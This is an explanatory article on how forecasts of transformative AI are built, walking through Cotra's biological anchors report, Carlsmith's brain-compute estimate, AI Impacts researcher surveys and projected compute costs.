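# AI timeline reports: how estimates of when transformative AI arrives are built, published and summarised

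## What an AI timeline report forecasts

An AI timeline report estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a very high level of capability or have a very large effect on the world. The estimate is usually a spread of probabilities over years. The best-known report is a draft that Ajeya Cotra put online in September 2020, when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In the forum post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still in flux.

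Cotra set out to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. It is hard to forecast an invention directly, so she estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to pay for that much.

### Training, compute and scale

Programmers create a modern AI system by training a neural network on examples, instead of writing out the rules it follows. A neural network is a large web of adjustable numbers, which are set at random to begin with. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, gives the example of a network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The network outputs a label for a picture, and the training software compares it with the right label and adjusts the numbers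 so that similar pictures will get a better answer. After enough pictures, the network can sort ones that were not among its examples. Language models are trained in the same way, except that they predict the next fragment of a text.

Every guess and correction is a calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. (FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) Training compute is the total FLOP used in a training run. It grows with the number of training examples and with the size of the network, because a bigger network needs more operations per example. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. At roughly six operations per number per fragment, its training compute was 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

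Forecasters count quantities like this in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase. This is useful when the gaps are so wide that a factor of two hardly matters. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take days to months of thought, would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021. He also cited Cotra's projection that AI companies might one day be able to spend $1 trillion or more on training. The two figures are six orders of magnitude apart, a gap that cheaper hardware, better software and bigger budgets would have to close.

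Compute helps predict capability partly because bigger networks can learn more complex tasks, and partly because of an observed pattern called scaling, in which more compute yields better models. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, with each tenfold increase cutting the error by about the same proportion. GPT-3 followed a few months later and was far larger than its predecessor and visibly more capable.

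The curve relates compute to errors in predicting text, but it doesn't show at what point a model could do a scientist's job, so Cotra took that point from estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution. She also had to assume that compute is the bottleneck. As Karnofsky acknowledges, the method assumes that if somebody could pay for the training run, transformative AI would probably follow. But a company also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, and that last part could be prohibitively difficult. The calculation therefore estimates when the training run becomes affordable, and the arrival of transformative AI is an inference from that date.

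### Reading a spread of probabilities

Karnofsky summarises the report's forecast as a more than 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. These figures are cumulative, so the 50% for 2055 includes the 10% for 2036. Subtracting gives a chance of about 40% for 2036 to 2055 and about 30% for 2055 to 2100. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that it never arrives.

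The probability averages about two percentage points a year between 2036 and 2055, and well under one point a year after that. Most of it falls in the middle decades, with a long, thin tail of later dates. The 50% date is called the median, and it is not necessarily the most likely year.

Two forecasts can have similar medians and still differ on how likely transformative AI is to arrive this century. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reviewed old predictions in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, including Karnofsky's forecast for transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Cotra's report gives the same figure for 2036, and its median is five years from Karnofsky's. Karnofsky called his best guesses similar to the report's. But he gives about a one in three chance that the century ends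 without transformative AI, while the report gives one in five. That difference matters for long-run planning, and comparing the medians doesn't reveal it.

Judging whether a spread was right also takes some care. If transformative AI arrived in 2034, a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 would not have been proved wrong, since things with a 10% chance do happen. But one who had said 60% would have done better, and the difference between them would become clear over many such questions.

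### Different events, different dates

Reports that seem to disagree about "when AI arrives" are often about different things. These five events come up again and again:

| Event | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
| PASTA (Karnofsky's term) | AI can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology |
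| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

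An Automated Coder can replace the programmers at an AI company, while TED-AI can do nearly all cognitive work. Both terms describe abilities that an AI could have before people had used it much. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect on the world, so people also have to put the AI to use, and factories, laboratories and governments have to change. This could take years after the ability exists.

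Karnofsky's summary has this problem. He defines the event as PASTA, an ability, but takes his probabilities from reports about transformative AI. If the ability comes first, those probabilities are too low for PASTA. He acknowledged this but did not think it a major issue. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for a justification, since PASTA might come materially sooner than transformative AI as the technical reports define it. That seems a fair request, because substituting one event for the other skips the large question of how long the world takes to change after research is automated.

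A single forecaster will give different dates for different events. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, and 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means TED-AI. Forecasters can also give different dates for the same event. In January 2026 Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was December 2030. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published a newer view. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes the group's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

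An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, is another event. Lifland's record of Kokotajlo's past medians shows how easily such events can be confused. He plots the medians as one line for AGI, but the November 2020 entry rests on a remark about a "point of no return", the November 2023 entry on a forecast that AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry on the date of the intelligence explosion. Lifland quotes the statements behind these three entries, so readers can check them, but a reader who sees only the line would assume that all the entries refer to the same event.

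A small change in the threshold can move the forecast date a lot. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave even odds that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks humans are paid for, and that within 50 years it could do 99%.

### One survey, two wordings

The clearest evidence on the effect of question wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent got one of two differently worded questions about human-level performance, chosen at random.

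One version concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned "full automation of labor" (FAOL), meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

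The combined forecast for HLMI reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For FAOL it reached 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The peer-reviewed version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025 under the same title, keeps all four figures. The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appeared in earlier surveys. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

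Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap of about 70 years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question came after a warm-up, in which respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job likely to be among the last to go. People may also have pictured physical labour when they thought of occupations, or read "automation" as adoption despite the instructions. The warm-up seems a more likely explanation than fear of disruption, because it made people think about hard cases just before they answered, and the fear would have to be very strong to add that much time. This is a guess, because the survey did not test the explanations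 separately.

The survey also varied how it asked about the same event. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups' answers equal weight. The 2023 survey's widely noticed finding was that the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier since 2022, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two groups.

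Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the FAOL date. Using the original method, he got 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. By that method the FAOL forecast does not reach 80% until 2843, because a large group of respondents gave full automation almost no chance even over very long periods. Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions, which with his other changes gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also urges writers to quote two points on the curve and never the median alone. That advice is sound, but the merger is more doubtful, because the 2073 date falls between respondents' answers to the two questions and hides the conflict between them. Adamczewski himself claims only moderate confidence in the merger.

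AI Impacts ran a newer round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the analysis covers 1,580 respondents and puts the 50% dates at 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Both dates are earlier than in the previous round, but they are still 56 years apart. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they reflect nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

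Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them fairly new to the field, who were given essentially the same definition of HLMI. Half of them expected it by 2030, 12 years earlier than the researchers' date from the newest AI Impacts round. That gap is big, but much smaller than the one between the forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations".

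A modelled report such as Cotra's breaks the date into inputs and connects them with a model written in Python, so a reader who rejects one input can change it and see how the answer changes. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a running probability. This works best for events that a judge can certify, and a judge could not certify that a change was "as big as the Industrial Revolution". A survey collects people's final estimates but little of the reasoning behind them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, grants that trustworthy quantitative models are better where they exist, and asks readers to treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates. Cotra's model may not meet that standard, because its inputs are themselves judgements, and Karnofsky considers the number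 of them a weakness of the method. Technical reviewers argued most about the input for how much computing it takes for a model to practise the tasks it has to learn.

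## From the human brain to the size of a training run

The biological anchors method starts from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence available to Cotra as a benchmark. She needed to know how powerful a computer would have to be to match it. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), her colleague Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating this.

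### The brain's computing power

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra summarised the calculation in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. If 10¹⁵ synapses fire about once a second, and each firing is worth one FLOP or a little more, the brain runs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This leaves out whatever happens inside the nerve cells, but there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so a cell's inner workings would have to require over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total.

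Many people find this too simple for an organ that nobody understands well, and suspect that the brain does a lot more computing. Carlsmith looked at several places where the extra computing might happen and found most of them implausible.

His other three methods serve mainly as checks. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts it less, because the machine may not do everything the tissue does and the tissue may not be typical of the brain. The limit method sets an upper bound by combining the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The communication method works from how much information the parts of the brain can send one another, and Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

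He thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He considers mechanistic estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He describes these as back-of-the-envelope numbers. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. He also counts only arithmetic, although a computer that had too little memory or moved data too slowly would fall short however many FLOP/s it had.

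The estimate is also of how much computing power is enough, which may exceed the minimum needed. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter account of the work, Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a similar bridge, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

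Computers this powerful already existed in 2020. Carlsmith estimates that a V100, then a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and costs around $10,000, so ten of them would reach his central figure. Earlier forecasters, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had predicted when human-level AI would arrive based largely on when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra thought their dates were too early, because someone with such a computer still has to find the program to run on it. In machine learning, training is the search for that program, and each of her six anchors is a guess at how much computing it takes.

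### Why the model is ten times the size of the brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) assumes that a transformative model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time taken to process three or four words. The unit therefore measures how much computation goes into each word, regardless of how fast the model runs. A model that read a thousand times faster than a person, using a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s, would use the same FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

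The factor of ten over the human brain is the net result of two guesses. Cotra subtracted one order of magnitude because she thought transformative AI might need that much less, since it doesn't have to do everything a person can do. She added two because engineers tend to do worse than evolution. In the interview she compared cameras with eyes, which are smaller, resolve more detail and take far less energy to make. Solar panels beat leaves at turning sunlight into energy, but they cost much more to produce. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, briefly investigated such comparisons and found human technologies about one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, and three to five worse in the cost of making them.

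The comparison with nature also solves a problem with using the brain estimate alone. Somebody could have made much the same argument about synapses in 1950 and got the same answer, although algorithms improved enormously over the next 70 years. By contrast, the result of a comparison with nature depends on when it is made, since cameras did worse against eyes in 1960 than they do now. Cotra also made the spread around her factor of ten wide enough that ten years of progress in algorithms, in either direction, would not change the estimate much.

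As a sanity check, she compared AI systems with animals. By her numbers, the largest models of 2020 should have been only somewhat more capable than a bee and well short of a mouse, which she didn't think was obviously wrong. The test is weak because there is no agreed scale for ranking a language model against a bee. It could probably catch an error of ten orders of magnitude, but not one of two or three.

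### The six anchors and their weights

A model's size doesn't determine how much training it needs, and the anchors estimate that amount differently. Three of them are based on training a large neural network of the usual kind, and differ only in how long the model must work before it gets useful feedback. The genome anchor keeps the same amount of computing per second but gives the model far fewer adjustable numbers to learn. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the model's size. The lifetime anchor takes its total computing from one person's upbringing, and the evolution anchor takes it from the whole history of animals with nerve cells.

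All the estimates assume 2020 algorithms plus two to five years of work on applying them. Many readers know the numbers from Epoch AI's 2022 visual summary, which differs from Cotra's text in several places, so the table gives both.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Cotra's median (FLOP) and weight | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸, 5% | 10²⁸, 5% |
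| Short horizon | A large network, with 1 second to 17 minutes per sample | 10³¹, 20% | 10³², 15% |
| Genome | The same computing per second, but as few adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³, 10% | 10³³, 10% |
| Medium horizon | A large network, with 17 minutes to 12 days per sample | 3 × 10³⁴, 30% | 3 × 10³⁴, 30% |
| Long horizon | A large network, with 12 days to 32 years per sample | 10³⁸, 15% | 10³⁷, 20% |
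| Evolution | The computing of all animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10⁴¹, 10% | 10⁴¹, 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% | 10% |

Epoch's version moves five percentage points of weight from the short horizon to the long one, which makes an early arrival slightly less likely than in Cotra's.

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the smallest amount of compute needed to train transformative AI. She set the weights partly from the top down, starting with a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% for the long-horizon anchor's compute or less. She then gave the four smaller anchors 65% in total, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She thought someone could defend 75% instead of 90%, or about a third instead of 80%, but not much less. In the interview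 she called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and said that almost all the criticism she had received was about them.

### A neural network anchor, step by step

Cotra's formula for the neural network anchors is

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one training sample. The last term, KP^α, is the number of samples, which depends on P, the number of parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network.)

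F is 10¹⁶, as above. To get P, Cotra noted that typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and guessed that a transformative model would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. She based these speeds on how fast people talk, read and react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30. Dividing F by this makes P about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in her brain estimate.

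The exponent α measures how quickly the need for data grows with model size. The two should in theory grow in proportion, which would make α equal to 1. OpenAI's 2020 experiments with language models suggested a lower value, and Cotra chose a central value of 0.8. She sets the constant K to 1,700 in an example about training a model to pick up new video games. (The formula for that example uses 10¹¹ parameters by mistake. The printed answer of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from the 3 × 10⁹ parameters given in her text.) With these values the number of samples is 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, roughly two per parameter.

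The medium-horizon anchor has a median H of 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. Multiplying the three terms gives

10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁴) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

The published median is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. Cotra's medians come from a simulation that draws every input from a wide distribution, so a reader who multiplies the central inputs should expect a gap of this size. The gap is small compared with the range of possible answers, which spans some 22 orders of magnitude. Working backwards from her median gives about 10¹⁴ samples, or one for every three parameters. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), shortens the formula to H × 10³⁰, which gives results within a factor of about three of each of Cotra's three medians.

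The formula also shows why Cotra considers the brain's FLOP/s the most important input. If the brain estimate rises tenfold, so do F and P. Ten times the parameters need about 6.3 (10^0.8) times the samples, so the training run becomes about 63 times larger. The four orders of magnitude between Carlsmith's 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ therefore become about seven orders of magnitude of training compute.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind challenged the rule for data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text, and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 fragments of text per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion fragments. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that had been trained on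 far less text using about the same amount of compute.

At the size of GPT-3, Cotra's rule was already close to this, requiring about ten samples per parameter, although GPT-3 itself had fewer than two. But the required ratio falls as models grow, to only two samples per parameter at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Using twenty at that size would require 6 × 10¹⁵ samples and make the training run about nine times larger.

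That would be the whole effect if model size stayed fixed, but Chinchilla gives reason to doubt that it would. If a network can match one four times its size by seeing more data, a transformative model might also need fewer parameters than Cotra assumed, which would bring the training compute back down. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data, and their result can't establish how much compute transformative AI needs. An increase of about one order of magnitude seems a fair upper guess for Chinchilla's effect on these anchors, and that was already within Cotra's error bars.

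### Effective horizon length

Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was H, the effective horizon length, which she defines as the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. A language model's guess at a word can be checked immediately. A model might play StarCraft for ten minutes before it wins or loses, or work on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before its answer can be checked. The longest horizons are those of evolution, where an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to. Alexander's review contrasts a slot machine, where the result comes at once, with running a company, where it may take years.

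H multiplies the rest of the formula, so if feedback takes a day instead of a second, each sample requires 86,400 times as much compute. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and her three neural network anchors together cover one second to a billion seconds, or nine orders of magnitude.

Her case for a long horizon begins with how slowly AI systems learn. Professional players master StarCraft or the battle game Dota in a few years of training, while DeepMind's AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years and OpenAI's Dota system practised for 7,000. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does, and that researchers were unlikely to write a learning algorithm that good by hand. Training would have to produce a model that was itself a good learner, which researchers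 call meta-learning. Evolution did something similar by letting animals live and breed, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two models learns better, each training sample could be months long.

Cotra lists several ways around this. People can reward a model straight away for actions they expect to be useful later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones. The long-range part of a task may also be simple. OpenAI's Dota system beat humans with a horizon of about two minutes, in a game that lasts about 20 minutes, because its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

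Real training would mix skills of different lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a fraction q of the samples goes to skills that take a second, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. When q is 0.8, the average horizon in Cotra's spreadsheet is 15 minutes. When q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Nobody had measured q, so a forecaster could defend either figure. Cotra was at first sympathetic to the view that the long skills would take up most of the compute, but ended up very unsure.

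*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) reports later experiments that bear on part of this. They measured how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, scales with the size of the model. The compute needed followed the same kind of curve as in language models, with a similar exponent, which supports the general shape of Cotra's formula. But only part of the number of samples needed grew with the horizon. The rest depended on the task and stayed the same however long the horizon was. Training on long tasks should therefore take less compute than the formula implies, unless rewards are also rare. The experiments did not cover rare rewards, which would increase the compute needed.

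In the 2021 interview, Cotra described a test using a puzzle game like Baba Is You, where a good player might need an hour to finish a level and gets no score along the way. If a model learned such a game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put more weight on the short-horizon anchor.

By 2026 Alexander thought he could judge the horizons in hindsight. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he argues that a horizon of seconds was too short, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not general intelligence. He argues that a horizon of years was too long, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. The second point is good, and Cotra had made a version of it herself. The first relies on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task takes skilled humans, which is a different quantity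 from effective horizon length. A model might learn to do hour-long tasks mainly from feedback that arrives every second. Its success at those tasks would then be evidence for a short effective horizon, which is close to the opposite of Alexander's reading.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the training compute of GPT-3. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Cotra estimated that a run of that size would cost about $10 million in 2019. Her published median for this anchor is 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times higher, which she reached in two steps.

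The first step multiplies the total by a thousand. Cotra gives four reasons for it:

- AI systems already need far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 read as much text as a human could in about 100 lifetimes.
- In the neural network anchors, making the model ten times larger raises the training compute almost a hundredfold. A comparable adjustment to a lifetime total therefore has to be bigger than ten.
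- Training resembles manufacturing more than running, and Christiano found that human technologies compare worst with nature in what they cost to make.
- Babies may be born with a feel for faces, objects and language, which a model would have to acquire somehow.

None of these reasons leads to the figure of a thousand, and Cotra calls her choice somewhat arbitrary. That figure puts the median at 10²⁷ FLOP, with a long tail of higher values.

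The second step uses the fact that transformative AI did not exist in 2020. AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a run of that size were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, left the probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged and reduced those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime median up to 10²⁸.

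People who expected AI very soon objected that Cotra credited markets with too much foresight, and she agreed that the adjustment comes close to ruling out their view in advance. A company can only buy a training run if it knows which one to buy, and the lifetime anchor is most plausible if what was missing was a better way of learning, which money alone would not have supplied. However, Cotra was estimating what 2020 algorithms could do with a few more years of work. That excludes an algorithm nobody was close to finding, and she accounts for later improvements separately, when she works out how the requirement shrinks over time. The adjustment seems reasonable on those terms, but it means the model gives little weight to a sudden discovery of a much better learning algorithm.

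The deeper disagreement is about which part of human history corresponds to training. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that it is the learning a person does within one lifetime. On this view, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write before training starts, and evolution corresponds to writing that code. Researchers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's computation to build AI, just as they don't have to repeat it to design a camera. Cotra answered in the interview that humans may learn quickly because evolution found a very good learning algorithm, and that somebody still has to find one for AI. Existing algorithms learn much more slowly than people do, so she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

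### The genome and evolution anchors

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, a compact recipe for a large brain. Evolution searched through such recipes instead of adjusting each synapse, and for the genome anchor Cotra supposed that researchers could do the same. Their model would run on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but have only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters to learn, about 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network anchors. Feedback would come as slowly as it did for evolution, so Cotra set the horizon at 1 to 32 years. The small number of parameters outweighs the long horizon, and the median estimate of training compute is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

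Taken literally, this requires a network in which each parameter takes part in millions of operations per second, where 1 to 100 per input is normal. Nobody knew how to build one. Cotra found a looser reading more convincing, in which the genome only indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-range.

Cotra also argued against both readings. Mice have genomes about the same size as those of humans. If genome size determines how much training it takes to learn to learn, a model with part of a mouse's brainpower should be able to learn to master new video games after less than $3 million of training. The ordinary neural network estimate was $200 million. Several groups had tried to build models that learn this way, and none had got that far by 2020, which counts against the $3 million estimate and fits the $200 million one. Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

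The evolution anchor assumes that researchers can do no better than natural selection did. Animals with nerve cells have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra supposed that for most of that time the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment, each running at 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Using worms is more reasonable than it sounds, because seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes.

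There are good reasons to think this is too high. Natural populations grow as large as their food supply allows, but researchers who had to supply the computing for each animal could use fewer animals. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood, and researchers could design cleaner tests. And AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computing than animal brains did in one second of evolution. Cotra accepted such points but left the anchor unchanged. She had spent the least time on it, and she suspected that she had left out some computing that would raise the estimate, such as whatever came before true nerve cells.

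Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains and leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment, which may be its largest omission. For the other anchors this is a fair simplification, because running a game or a stream of text takes little computation compared with a large network. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether the same is true of an environment rich enough to select for intelligence, and objects to treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as a safe upper limit. That objection seems right. Cotra herself wrote only that the model's computation would "likely" outweigh the environment's, and the 10% she gave to "none of these" leaves some room for error.

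### How much the choice of anchor matters

Some critics thought that nearly all the anchors were too high. Kokotajlo made the best-known argument of this kind in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOM" stands for order of magnitude. He asked what researchers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times more compute. He sketched five projects, including an enormous game-playing agent, a much larger language model and a rerun of evolution in simulation, and argued that at least one of them would very probably be transformative. He also argued that anyone who is nearly sure that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough should put a good part of the probability in the first six, which AI companies could reach much sooner, instead of putting it all near the twelfth.

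Twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's training run is about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Four of Cotra's anchors have medians below that, and they carry 65% of her weight, so she also gave a run of that size a good chance of being enough. The main disagreement is over the first six orders of magnitude, up to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, where only the lifetime anchor has its median. Kokotajlo's projects can't settle this, since nobody could run them, and a sketch of a project tends to leave out the parts that would go wrong. But his second step is hard to dismiss, because its only premise is that nobody knows where the threshold lies. This step matters most to people who are already more confident than Cotra was that 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough.

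The median forecast hardly depends on how the anchors are weighted. Alexander found in 2026 that the estimate barely changed when he kept only the anchor he considered most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Cotra had also tried giving all six anchors equal weight, and then using only the three neural network anchors, and both times the median stayed close to her own.

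Averaging the exponents in the table shows why. Cotra's weights give an average of about 34.5, equal weights give 34.3, and the three neural network anchors alone give 34.5. The medium-horizon anchor's exponent is also 34.5, and the lower and higher anchors are about equally far from it, so they cancel out. Alexander wonders whether this is the method working as it should or just luck. Either way, the agreement is weak evidence that the middle is correct, because an error the anchors share, such as a wrong figure for the brain, would move most of them in the same direction.

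The balance also doesn't hold for dates far from the middle of the forecast. Cotra told her interviewer that equal weights gave similar odds of transformative AI within 30 years but quite different odds within five or ten, because they more than triple the weight on the lifetime anchor. Those early years mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether there was a real chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years.

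## When that much computing becomes affordable

The median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is a hundred billion times the training compute of GPT-3. To turn that figure into a date, she had to estimate how quickly the gap would close. Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets increase training compute, and forecasters multiply that compute by the gain from better algorithms to get "effective compute". A developer with ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

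*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the computing requirement and relatively little on these trends. Yet plausible changes to the trends move her median by a decade or more, while changing the weights on the anchors hardly moves it.

### Prices, budgets and algorithms

Cotra projected that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year. She expected prices to level off after falling by a factor of a million. Even at the initial rate, that would take 50 years, so the limit mostly affects the later part of her forecast.

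She assumed that spending on the most expensive training run would rise quickly to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she chose 2025 as the turning point because she expected the rapid growth of the early 2020s to slow down. Epoch was also cautious, since its researchers had found that an earlier OpenAI analysis overstated the growth of training compute, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it.

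Cotra also capped the cost of a training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the cap was about $210 billion. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches that cap around 2040, or slightly later because the economy grows in the meantime. After that, the budget can grow only as fast as the economy.

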